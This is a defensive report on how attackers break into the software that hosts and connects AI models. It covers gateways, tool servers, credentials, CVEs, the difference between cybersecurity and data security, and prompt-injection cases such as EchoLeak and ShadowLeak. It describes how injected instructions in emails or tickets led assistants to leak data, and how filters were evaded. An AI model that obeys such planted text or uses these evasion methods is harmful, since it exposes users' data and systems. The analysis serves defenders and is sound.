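# Cybersecurity Risks from Generative AI Components: How Attackers Gain Access to the Systems That Host and Connect AI Models

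## The parts of a generative AI system and what an intrusion into it is

A generative AI model is a file of numbers that a program uses to compute text, images or code in response to an input. The file alone cannot read or change any records. Companies make it useful by surrounding it with other software: a program that runs it, a service that passes requests to it, a database that supplies it with documents and, increasingly, tools that use its output to change records or run code. The term generative AI component covers the model and any software, file or service that runs it, supplies its input or acts on its output. Components run on host systems (machines and cloud accounts) and can reach connected systems such as databases, mailboxes and code repositories. An intrusion occurs when an attacker gains unauthorised use of a host system or a connected system. The cybersecurity risk of a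 generative AI system is the risk that an attacker runs code, uses accounts, or alters or stops systems.

Few organisations run an entire generative AI system themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a provider hosts the model behind an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for one program to call another; a developer adds instructions, documents and tools; and end users talk to the result. The provider controls the model, the machinery that runs it and the interface that meters its use, while the developer controls only the software that assembles the model's input. A company that hosts a model privately also takes on much of the provider's share. Anyone assessing a system has to establish early which parts are theirs to inspect.

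### The support assistant

A hypothetical online shop runs a support assistant to answer its customers. When a customer asks in a chat window why an order is late, the assistant looks up similar complaints, reads the order and may change the delivery date or address. Its gateway holds keys to three model providers, and its retrieval store holds 200,000 past support tickets. One tool can read and write the order database. A code worker runs short programs that the model writes, for example to work out how late a carrier has been over the past month. The worker's cloud role can read all of the shop's storage. The shop also runs its own small model on a rented machine to sort incoming messages by subject.

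All of this is ordinary. The broad cloud role, for example, is the kind of permission that a developer grants in the first week to get things working and that nobody reviews afterward.

### What each part does and which credentials it holds

A credential is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access to a system. A customer's message first reaches the application, which here is the chat page and the program behind it. The application tracks who has logged in and stores the conversation. Its credentials typically include the login to its own database and a key to the gateway.

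The gateway passes requests to the model providers so that developers do not have to write separate code for each one. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, routes calls to more than 100 providers, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attacker who takes over its server gets all the provider keys on it, the secrets that decrypt its stored credentials, and all the prompts and responses that pass through it. This exposure is inherent in how gateways work. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the encrypted connection from the application usually ends at the gateway, where the operator can read prompts, tool calls and credentials and can alter the answers. The same paper cites a measurement of 428 such services, called commodity routers, that found malicious code in returned tool calls and one transfer out of a wallet belonging to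 the researchers.

An attacker's own tool gives a good inventory of where credentials sit on a gateway machine. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, put a honeypot on the internet, a decoy server that imitates AI services and runs nothing an attacker sends. Over eight weeks it received 601 requests from three addresses, each carrying a program to harvest credentials from a LiteLLM host. The program's targets were:

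- the settings that each running process keeps in memory, with about 80 named values to look for;
- the gateway's configuration file;
- the folders in which container software places secrets;
- the cloud provider's identity service, which issues temporary credentials to programs on the machine;
- the secret managers that those temporary credentials open;
- in a later version, the access token that Kubernetes, software for managing containers across many machines, gives to a workload.

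Three addresses and one decoy cannot show how common such attacks are, and Hammouchi and Lenzini do not claim that they do. Their work is still useful as a list of places to check. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* notes that gateways can also hold cloud permissions and links to internal systems. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), the security company Wiz has argued that companies should protect gateways as top-tier assets and stop treating them as developer tooling.

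The orchestration framework assembles the input for each call to a model. It combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, documents from the retrieval store, notes from earlier conversations and the results of tools. It then reads the model's output, runs any tool call the output contains, and feeds the result back to the model. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions. One customer message may lead to several calls through the gateway before the loop ends. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a hospital assistant of this kind and divides its orchestrator into a planner that lays out the steps, an executor that calls the tools, and a pipeline that holds intermediate results. The framework tends to hold access tokens for all the other components because it has to call them.

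An inference server loads the model into memory and computes its answers. The three providers run their own, and Zhou and colleagues describe how such servers batch different customers' requests on shared chips to save money. The shop has to look after the inference server for its sorting model. That server needs few credentials: the cloud identity of its machine and often a token for downloading models.

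Model weights are numbers and hold no credentials, but they matter to an intrusion because loading certain file formats runs code. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious weights on public download sites that exploited pickle, a Python format for saving objects, to run an attacker's code on the machine that loaded them. The newer SafeTensors format reduces that danger but does not guarantee how the model will behave.

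The retrieval store keeps documents in a searchable form, and the framework fetches the most relevant ones for each question (retrieval-augmented generation). The store commonly holds a login to the system the documents come from. Customers wrote much of the text in the support assistant's 200,000 tickets, so strangers' words routinely enter the model's input.

A tool server offers tools to the agent, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. Zhang and colleagues explain that a common protocol is appealing because it reduces the number of connectors needed for N applications and M tools from N × M to N + M, so 10 applications and 20 tools need 30 connectors instead of 200. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers. The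 protocol came out without authentication, and its developers added a login standard in March 2025. A tool server holds credentials for the systems it connects to, such as a database login, a mailbox token or a repository key. The framework often places a tool's description straight into the model's input, so whoever wrote the description has some influence over what the model does.

The code-execution worker's normal function is to run programs that the model writes and no person has reviewed. On most other machines, running such code would count as an intrusion. The worker usually acts under a cloud role, a set of permissions that the company attaches to a machine instead of a person. All the other parts depend on the cloud account, where the company rents its machines, keeps its files and assigns its roles. An administrator's login to this account is worth more to an intruder than any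 single one of those parts.

The reach of a component is everything it can read, change or run with the permissions it holds. For the support assistant it looks like this:

| Part | Account or credential | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Login to its own database; key to the gateway | Reads and writes every customer's conversations; sends any request to the gateway |
| Gateway | Keys to three model providers | Reads and can alter every prompt and answer; spends the shop's money with all three providers |
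| Orchestration framework | Tokens for the gateway, retrieval store, tool server and code worker | Directs all four, and so can cause whatever they are able to do |
| Inference server (sorting model) | Cloud identity of one rented machine | Reads every incoming message; can change how the shop sorts them |
| Model weights | None | None alone; the inference server's reach if the file runs code on loading |
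| Retrieval store | Login to the ticket system | Reads and changes 200,000 support tickets |
| Tool server | Login to the order database | Reads and changes every order |
| Code worker | Cloud role | Runs any program the model writes; reads all company storage |
| Cloud account | Administrators' logins | Creates, changes and deletes every machine, role and store that the shop rents |

The last column lists much more access than the parts need to do their jobs. The code worker needs a month of delivery records but can also read the payroll and the backups. The tool server can rewrite every customer's order, though it needs only one at a time.

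### The vocabulary of security

Security specialists classify harm by whether it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined these terms in a 2004 standard, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information, and integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. A loss of availability is the disruption of access to, or use of, information or a system, according to the standard as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. An intruder who reads the shop's tickets harms confidentiality, one who changes delivery addresses harms integrity, and one who switches off the gateway harms availability.

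Authentication is NIST's term for verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorisation, in one of NIST's definitions, is verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. A system can authenticate users properly and still fail to check what they are authorised to do. The Hacker News describes a case in LiteLLM, where an ordinary user with a valid login could create a key and specify which functions it would open, and the gateway stored that list without checking it against the user's role. Other systems have no authentication at all. Hammouchi and Lenzini observe that AI serving software often ships on the assumption that the surrounding network is trustworthy. For example, the dashboard of Ray, a system for spreading computing jobs over many machines, has no login by design, and according to its documentation, the operator is responsible for putting up a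 firewall. They also cite a study of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services that found authentication widely absent.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker can use. Publicly recorded software flaws receive a CVE number, made up of a year and a serial number. The LiteLLM flaw just described is CVE-2026-47101. Most also receive a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In versions 3 and 4, a score of 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 to 10.0 is critical.

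NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS does not measure risk. The scores in the US National Vulnerability Database cover only the innate characteristics of a flaw, not the circumstances of the organisation that has it. When a vendor publishes no details, the database's staff assume the worst and assign 10.0. A flaw in the shop's sorting model server and one in its gateway could therefore both score 9.8, even though the gateway flaw would matter far more.

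The definitions collected in NIST's *Sandbox* describe a sandbox as a restricted environment that prevents potentially malicious software from accessing any resource it isn't authorised to use. In the support assistant, a sandbox around the code worker may stop a program from accessing the rest of the machine, but if the shop has authorised the worker to read all company storage, a program inside the sandbox can read it too.

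### The stages of an intrusion

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It groups techniques under tactics, which are what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describes initial access as getting into the network, execution as running malicious code, privilege escalation as gaining higher-level permissions, lateral movement as moving through the environment, and impact as manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. Older lists of the tactics are slightly out of date. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record that it split the tactic of evading defences into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April and added techniques that concern AI in October.

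Five stages are usually enough to describe an intrusion into a generative AI system: entry, code execution or account use, escalation, lateral movement, and effect. Suppose an attacker finds a vulnerability in the inference server of the shop's sorting model, the least important model in the company. The attacker sends the server a malformed request (entry) and runs a program there under a restricted account (code execution). The attacker then uses a second flaw to become administrator of the machine (escalation), finds a login key that an engineer left on the disk, and uses it to log in to the machine that hosts the gateway (lateral movement). There the attacker copies the three provider keys, the company's most valuable, runs up bills with them and stops the service (effect).

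Not every intrusion needs all five stages. An attacker who gets a program to run in the code worker can skip the middle stages, escalating privileges and moving to other systems, because the worker's cloud role already allows it to read all company storage.

Nagaraja and Bahsi plan defences using a shorter sequence, in which an attack path has preconditions, an execution step that only matters once the preconditions hold, and an impact. In their example, the attacker first needs control of what enters the prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting someone else's connection, and then performs the injection. Stronger authentication makes the precondition harder to meet, filters on the prompt make execution harder, and narrower data access limits the impact. Dividing the path this way helps a team see which stage its spending would address.

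### Three ways in, and the one that tools add

Attackers get into these systems through flawed software, through harmful components that the company obtained from others, and through text that the model obeys.

The familiar way in is through flawed software. Gateways, inference servers and frameworks have flaws such as missing login checks and mishandled inputs, as other programs do, and attackers already exploit them. eSecurity Planet reports that attackers exploited LiteLLM on Wiz's decoy systems. A company can also bring in a harmful component itself, when someone downloads a model file, adapter, software package or tool server that an attacker has prepared. Zhou and colleagues treat this supply chain as a separate trust boundary, because an attacker who controls a checkpoint or the library that loads it can compromise the host without sending it a request.

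The third way in is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the model. In the indirect form, as Zhang and colleagues define it, the attacker puts the text into a web page, document or email that the model later retrieves in normal operation, and never interacts with the model. Jailbreaking is a different technique that gets a model to produce output its safety rules forbid, although an attacker may combine the two.

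Models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive all text, whatever its source, as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text). Zhou and colleagues rank the text that the framework assembles by privilege, with the developer's instructions first, the user's message second and third-party content last, but nothing in current models enforces this ranking. Fritz, who helped demonstrate indirect prompt injection in 2023, regards the failure to separate data from instructions as the core issue in *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and sees no clear way to separate them.

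Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text into a form field and the database runs it as a command. *Generative AI Security* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and explains why the remedy, parameterised queries, does not carry over to language models. Parameterised queries work because the programmer marks in advance which part is command and which part is data. A language model has to infer what to do from the text itself, and often from examples inside the data, so there may be no boundary between the two to mark.

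If a model only writes replies, a successful injection produces a bad reply, but if the model can also use tools, the injection can lead to an intrusion into other systems. Suppose an attacker files a support ticket that contains an instruction to redirect certain orders to a new address. Weeks later, a customer asks about a similar problem, the framework retrieves the ticket, and the model, if it follows the instruction, requests the order tool. The tool server logs in to the order database with a valid credential. The database authenticates the server, confirms that it has write permission, and changes the address. The attacker has not stolen a password or exploited a coding error. Zhang and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

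In ordinary software, a programmer writes the conditions under which the program changes an order, and an attacker must find a mistake in them. In an agent, the model works out those conditions each time from the text it has received, so an attacker can try to manipulate it by supplying text. A human clerk with database access can be tricked in the same way, and Zhu and colleagues expect attacks on generative AI to resemble social engineering more than technical exploits. However, the agent handles every message that arrives, and some systems let it act without a person's approval. Testing is needed to find out how often a particular model follows such text.

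Zhu and colleagues doubt that access control can do much about this, because nobody can say in advance which data and tools an open-ended request will need. This concern is reasonable for a general-purpose assistant with access to someone's whole mailbox and calendar. It applies less to the support assistant, because the shop could write a short list of its tasks, and it doesn't need to change orders for anyone except the customer in the conversation.

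## Telling a cybersecurity risk from a data security risk

Data security risk is the risk that someone discloses, steals or corrupts information, while cybersecurity risk, as defined earlier, concerns control over systems and accounts. One incident often causes both kinds of harm. For example, an intruder who takes over the shop's gateway can read what customers wrote, which is a data security harm, and send requests on the shop's three provider accounts, which is a cybersecurity harm.

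### Three questions to ask about an incident

Most incidents can be sorted with three questions:

1. By what route did the attacker enter?
2. What was the target?
3. What can the attacker now do?

How to classify an incident depends on what the attacker can now do. If the attacker has obtained or corrupted information and can do nothing more, it is a data security incident. If the attacker can run code, act through an account, or change or stop a system, it is a cybersecurity incident. If the attacker can do any of these things and has also obtained or corrupted information, it is both. The attacker's route and target matter for the repair because they show which weakness to fix and whose system to check.

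For example, an attacker could copy the shop's 200,000 support tickets by getting the assistant to reveal them in the chat window, logging in to the retrieval store with a password they found, or breaking into the code worker and using its cloud role. Each method exposes the same tickets but gives the attacker different access. An attacker who uses the chat window can only read the tickets. One who logs in to the store can also rewrite tickets and plant instructions in them for the model to retrieve later. One who breaks into the code worker can run programs and read the payroll too.

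The distinction depends on what the attacker can do, which may be more than the attacker has done so far. Logs are often incomplete in the first days after a compromise is discovered, so until investigators have evidence otherwise, they should assume that the attacker has all the access that the compromised component has.

The phrase "act through an account" should cover only cases where the attacker holds the account's credential or can make the account do something other than hand over information. Some account does the reading whenever a system gives out information, so if that reading counted, every disclosure would be a cybersecurity incident. The redirected order in the previous section meets the narrower definition and also corrupted a delivery address, so it is both a cybersecurity incident and a data security incident. A customer who lies in a support ticket has put false information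 into the store but has gained no new ability.

### Attacks that only use AI as a tool

Both risks concern attacks on the organisation's own AI system and the systems connected to it. A criminal may instead use a model to attack someone else, for instance by having it write malware to use against a bank. The bank then has a cybersecurity problem, but nobody has broken into the model's host or connected systems.

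Published schemes usually separate the use of AI to create cyber weapons or malware from attacks on AI systems. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) put the use of AI to develop cyber weapons in subdomain 4.2, under malicious actors and misuse, and attacks on AI systems in subdomain 2.2, under privacy and security. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) classify malware written by a model as harmful content, which has a separate taxonomy from attacks on AI systems. They also note that the two can overlap, since an attacker may use prompt injection to make a model write malware.

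The two can also occur together. If an attacker steals a provider key from the shop's gateway and uses the account to write malware against the bank, the shop has suffered an intrusion and the bank may suffer another. The shop needs to cancel the key and find out how the attacker got it. Stopping models from writing malware is mostly the provider's job.

### Published classifications

Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them into 24 subdomains. Subdomain 2.1 covers the compromise of privacy, including leaks of personal data and confidential intellectual property. Subdomain 2.2 covers vulnerabilities in AI systems, AI development tools and hardware, and its definition lists unauthorised access, system manipulation, and data and privacy breaches among the consequences. The two subdomains resemble the distinction between data security and cybersecurity,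 but they overlap because the vulnerabilities in 2.2 can cause the harm in 2.1 as well as other harms.

The detailed descriptions of 2.1 and 2.2 overlap. Slattery and colleagues place the extraction of private information through crafted prompts in 2.1, but 2.2 includes attacks that extract a model's data. They acknowledge that their domains are not mutually exclusive. They have not yet tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way, so whether a company's risk list labels a risk 2.1 or 2.2 may depend on who wrote the list.

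*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) partly addresses this problem by separating a risk from the mechanisms that produce it, which is close to separating the route from the result. Its ten top-level categories include "Privacy and Confidentiality" and "Security and Misuse". It treats leakage of personal information as one risk with three mechanisms: a model reveals something a user typed in, it reproduces something from its training data, or one customer's information reaches another customer.

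Their mapping of that risk to other schemes also shows how little those schemes agree. The leak matches the privacy subdomain of the MIT repository (Slattery and colleagues) and the "Data Privacy" area of NIST AI 600-1, the US standards institute's profile for generative AI. The nearest match in the EU's AI Act is Article 15(5), which covers confidentiality attacks. A compliance officer who starts from the Act would therefore treat preventing the leak as a security duty, while the other two schemes classify the leak as a privacy risk.

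In Cisco's framework, Chang and colleagues group 19 attacker objectives into common manipulation threats, data-related threats, and downstream threats and impact. They assign each technique to a single objective but warn that it may serve others. For example, they list prompt injection that spreads between agents under goal hijacking, although it can also enable data theft, system manipulation and privilege escalation. The technique alone is therefore not enough to classify a risk as cybersecurity or data security.

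Their separate list of threats to the Model Context Protocol comes closer to the test used here. Four of its 14 threat types concern data exfiltration and access, and another four concern code execution. But the data group includes manipulating write permissions for resources, which gives an attacker more than information.

NIST's work on adversarial machine learning leaves out much of the host system. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a presentation from NIST's Computer Security Division, Vassilev (2024) defines adversarial risk as deliberate action to disrupt, evade, compromise or abuse a model's operation or output. Vassilev classifies cybersecurity flaws in the platform that hosts the model separately, as inherent risk, and leaves them to other standards. The published taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, lists four attacker objectives for generative AI. According to Robust Intelligence, a company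 that helped write it, all of them except abuse also apply to predictive AI.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* makes a similar choice. It covers copying a model by exploiting its outputs, but not stealing the model through a flaw in a network device, because the institute assumes that ordinary cybersecurity measures will deal with that. This is a sensible way to keep the document short, but readers need to know that it leaves out flaws in gateways and inference servers.

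*Regulating under Uncertainty* (G'sell, 2024), a survey of AI governance from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, covers both cybersecurity and data security results but does not separate them. In the July 2024 draft, a list of common malicious attacks includes backdooring, defined as "negating normal authentication procedures to gain unauthorized access to a system", and exfiltration, "the theft or unauthorized removal or movement of data". The first definition would describe a cybersecurity result quite well, and the second a data security result. But the report presents both as examples of attacks on models, alongside data poisoning and the extraction of training data, and discusses privacy and data protection separately, among the legal challenges.

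### Cases near the boundary

Some attacks are hard to classify because their targets, such as model weights, training sets and keys, are both information and parts of a working system.

#### Training data extracted by questions

An attacker can use a model's ordinary interface to extract information it retained from training. G'sell describes research in which instructing ChatGPT to repeat a single word made it produce other text, including exact passages from its training data. This is a data security risk because the attacker can read the passages but cannot run anything on the provider's machines. It also becomes a cybersecurity risk if a passage contains a password that still works.

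How much information a model discloses depends on how hard someone tries to extract it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published results from the DecodingTrust benchmark, in which testers put email addresses in the input of an early version of GPT-4 and asked it to reveal them. The model disclosed none when the request came without an example, 51% after one demonstration of a model revealing an address, and 84% after three. The model is old and the addresses were in its input rather than its training data, so the figures are weak evidence about extraction from current models. But they show that a test with only simple questions can miss the problem.

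Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade leaks of training data more strictly than leaks of information that a user supplied, because the user at least knew the information was there. A model gets the worst severity score if it reproduces 30% of the tested items from training data, or 60% of those from a user. These thresholds are a first attempt, and they measure harm to the people concerned, not whether any leaked item gives access to an account.

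#### Weights copied from a server

An attacker who logs in to the shop's rented machine and copies the sorting model has stolen information and used a host system without permission, so the incident is both a data security risk and a cybersecurity risk. The shop can evict the intruder and rebuild the machine, but it cannot get the copy back, and the attacker can keep studying the model and look for customers' details in it.

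An attacker can approximate a model by sending it thousands of messages and recording the answers, without ever gaining access to the server that hosts it. This is only a data security risk. Using "model theft" for both this and copying the model from a compromised server hides the fact that, in the second case, an intruder may still be on the server.

#### A poisoned training set

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a training set to change how a model behaves. It can start as a data security incident and later become a cybersecurity incident as well. For example, an attacker might add false examples to the training set for a model that a shop will use to sort complaints. At first this is only a data security incident, because information has been corrupted but the attacker cannot do anything new. It also becomes a cybersecurity incident once the shop trains the model on those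 examples and puts it into service, because the attacker has then altered a system and may be able to steer it, for instance so that complaints about a certain kind of fraud go to the wrong queue.

The harm a poisoned model can do depends on what acts on its output. Putting a message in the wrong queue is a nuisance, but a model with access to the order tool could send goods to the attacker. Investigators also need to check how the attacker poisoned the training data. Submitting false tickets through the public form required no access, but an attacker who edited the stored training set must have had an account or access to a machine.

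#### A dataset file that runs code when loaded

When an attacker uses a dataset to run a program on the machine that opens the file, the risk is one of cybersecurity, as with the pickle files described earlier. This is so even though the word "dataset" suggests data security. The risk would be the same if the records inside were accurate and public, so a team that checks only whether the records are correct will not find the program. In their supply-chain taxonomy, Chang and colleagues classify files that execute code as format vulnerabilities and poisoned training data as model manipulation.

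#### A stolen provider key

A key is a short piece of text, so stealing one discloses information, but it also lets the attacker act. As soon as an attacker has a working key, they can send requests on the shop's account, which makes the theft a cybersecurity incident even before the shop is billed. The shop can cancel a key in minutes and make the stolen copy worthless, but nobody can cancel a customer's home address, which stays useful to a thief for years.

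### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files. An outsider could make Copilot give them confidential information just by sending an email. Aim Security found the flaw, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the company's attack.

The attack began with an email containing instructions worded as though for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts. The employee later asked Copilot a routine work question. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and wrote an answer containing an image address that encoded confidential details. Copilot's filter for removing links to outside sites missed a less common way of writing them.

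The employee's chat window then tried to load the image automatically, so nobody had to click. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. When it did so, the details appeared in the attacker's server logs.

Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used for concrete data theft in a production system, but the theft happened in a researchers' demonstration.

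The attacker used injected text to reach whatever the employee's Copilot could read. The attacker gained information but no other ability, so the result was a data security problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database both recorded it as a disclosure of information, although Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the database 7.5.

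Reddy and Gujral describe the outcome in stronger terms, as "full privilege escalation across LLM trust boundaries". This is partly right, because an outsider with no account caused Copilot to use an employee's access. But the outsider could not log in, change a file or run a program. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own, which is why the attacker needed the trick with the image. If Copilot had been able to send or delete messages, the same email might have had a cybersecurity result too. Whether an injection flaw has such a result therefore depends on the component's permissions, which a product update can change while the flaw stays the same.

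### The case against the distinction

Many security specialists would consider data security part of cybersecurity. The NIST standard described earlier covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of both information and systems, so a leaked ticket and a stopped server are both cybersecurity failures. Chang and colleagues base their definition of AI security on these three principles and add accountability, meaning people must be able to trace and control what an AI system does.

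Generative AI strengthens this objection, because text that a model reads can change what the model does. RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* ranks vulnerabilities in training data as the greatest overall risk among the components it examines, and recommends putting security controls at the data layers first. It also lists retrieval among the major points of exposure. If a company assigned training data and retrieval to a data team and left the security team only the servers, the security team would not oversee one of attackers' main ways in.

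The usual reply is practical. The two results tend to need different people, different controls and different responses, even when a single attack causes both. Chang and colleagues themselves list data security, with measures such as protecting retrieval databases and preventing leaks, separately from infrastructure security, with measures such as managing secrets and dividing networks into segments. An intrusion into the shop's gateway would create work of both kinds:

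| | Customers' prompts and answers | Provider keys and the gateway server |
|---|---|---|
| Likely owner | Privacy officer and the support department | Security team and the engineers who run the gateway |
| Control beforehand | Keep fewer messages and delete them sooner | Patch the gateway and restrict who can connect to it |
| First response | Work out whose messages the intruder could read | Isolate the server and cancel the keys |
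| Remaining problem | The intruder still has any copies | Any account or program the intruder left behind |

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty cited by Chang and colleagues, gives some support for keeping results separate. It requires its members to criminalise illegal access, interference with data and interference with systems, each in its own article. Chang and colleagues consider hijacking an AI system's goals an example of all three, so one act can count several times, depending on what it did.

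The reply is weaker where one person does all these jobs, as in many small companies. Some controls also serve both purposes. For example, narrowing the code worker's cloud role keeps the payroll out of an accidental leak and leaves an intruder with fewer permissions. The objection is correct that data security is part of cybersecurity as the standards define it, and a company gains little from keeping two separate risk registers. The distinction is more useful within a single incident record, with one entry for what happened to the information and another for what the attacker can do.

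*Position* (2024), a paper on how to report AI security incidents, similarly argues that a report should contain specific information about the AI system, the incident and its implications, in a structure that fits existing disclosure duties. It also argues that conventional lists of vulnerabilities are not enough, because many weaknesses of AI models are well known but nobody knows whether attackers exploit them in practice.

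### What goes wrong under a single heading

If the shop files the gateway intrusion only as a data breach, the privacy officer may write to the affected customers while the stolen keys still work. The intruder can keep spending the shop's money and reading new messages, so the count of affected customers will be out of date before the letters arrive.

The opposite mistake is to repair the servers but neglect the data. Engineers may rebuild the gateway, cancel the keys and close the incident without working out which conversations the intruder copied. If the training set was poisoned and the team trains a replacement model on the same corrupt examples, the new model can behave the same way as the old one.

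A company that treated an injection flaw like EchoLeak purely as a leak might only block outside images. That would close the route the attacker used to get data out, but the model would still follow instructions in strangers' emails, and those instructions could lead to actions once the model was given another tool. Reddy and Gujral recommend measures against both the injection and the leak, including separating outside content from trusted content in the model's input, limiting access according to where content came from, and setting stricter rules on what the chat window may load.

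How a risk is classified can also determine who looks for evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that arose when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email could make the research agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's site. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that searched its own browsers and computers for signs of a leak might have found none. OpenAI would have had to check its own records. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There is no public evidence of victims.

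Checklists can have the same gap as incident records. According to a Cisco blog post on NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy's diagram for generative AI leaves out supply-chain attacks because they are not specific to a model. A team that used the diagram as its full list of threats would test the support assistant for prompt injection and data extraction but could still load a model file that runs an attacker's program.

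## Finding flaws in the software that runs and connects models

Of the three ways in, flawed software is the easiest to check. Vendors usually publish which versions contain a flaw, so a team that knows exactly what it runs can find many serious weaknesses by comparing two lists. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every gateway, orchestration framework and inference server, including copies inside other products.
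2. Find out which of them a stranger can reach from the internet.
3. Compare their versions with published flaws.
4. Log in as an ordinary user and test what the software allows.
5. Patch whatever is vulnerable, or disconnect it.

Suppose the shop's gateway is LiteLLM, and a developer once tried Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, on a rented machine that is still running.

### Making the list

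Engineers who list their AI software from memory tend to leave out libraries that came with other programs. One such library is Starlette, a Python framework for handling web requests. Callahan (2026), in *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure*, names it as the framework underneath LiteLLM, MCP servers and the inference server vLLM, so an organization may have several copies that nobody there chose. To find them, an engineer can have the package manager list everything each program depends on, and repeat this inside every container, because a container brings its own copies. For a purchased product, the vendor has to supply the list (a software bill of materials).

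Old systems are easy to miss too. In October 2026 attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a service that stores teams' keys to AI providers. They got into a legacy system that the company was already decommissioning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). The shop's trial Langflow machine is a similar system. The monthly cloud bill can help find such systems because it includes machines that everyone has forgotten.

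Second, someone should try to connect to each component from outside the company's network, because diagrams show the intended design. They will not include a firewall rule that a developer opened for an afternoon's testing.

A version that fixes one flaw may still contain another, so a team has to check each version against all the known flaws, including those that were in the news months ago. Langflow fixed CVE-2026-33017 in version 1.9.0, but a second flaw, CVE-2026-9198, affects every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). A team that upgraded to 1.9.0 in the spring and stopped there was still vulnerable in the summer. Similarly, LiteLLM 1.83.9 fixes two flaws that the security company Check Point published in October, but attackers had already used a different flaw that LiteLLM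 fixed only in 1.84.0.

Some flaws never receive a CVE number. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that researchers at Pillar Security found a way for a malicious tool server to run code on the machine of a developer using OpenCode, a coding agent. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed the flaw on 28 September without a CVE number or an advisory. It had told the researchers that malicious tool servers were outside its threat model. Scanners that look for CVE numbers will not flag the old versions. One reason to upgrade routinely, even when no known flaw is listed, is to get fixes like this one.

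The fourth step finds unpublished flaws and mistakes in the shop's own settings. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Check Point advises LiteLLM users to confirm that users with limited roles really are limited. An engineer can create an account with the lowest role on a test copy of the gateway, then try each administrative function and confirm that it fails. These functions include reading the stored keys, changing the configuration, and creating a key with wider permissions than the account has.

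### Why the recurring flaws give access

Some servers, like the Ray dashboard described earlier, have no authentication. Others have a check that attackers can bypass. When a made-up token fails validation, LiteLLM versions with CVE-2026-59822 continue with an empty identity instead of refusing the request, and Callahan explains that this empty identity also passes the later checks. In the Starlette flaw, CVE-2026-48710, one malformed header can cause the login check and the router (the code that chooses which function to run) to get different addresses from the same request. The login check then treats the request as one for a public page, while the router opens a protected page.

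Orchestration frameworks exist partly to run code that developers put together, so an attacker only needs a way to supply some. *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) describes CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in which a public Langflow address accepted Python code in a request and executed it without a sandbox. In command injection, a program builds an operating-system command out of user-supplied text that contains a command of its own. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* identifies LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42271 as this type. In path traversal, the attacker supplies a file location that leads out of the folder the program meant to use. This can also end in code execution if the attacker can place a file where the system will later run it.

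Missing permission checks, like the one in LiteLLM described earlier, are another recurring type of flaw. Check Point found a second one in the same gateway that let any user change its settings while it was running (CVE-2026-35029) and then make it load a malicious Python module. An attacker can exploit such a flaw from any account on the gateway, including a former contractor's account that was never disabled.

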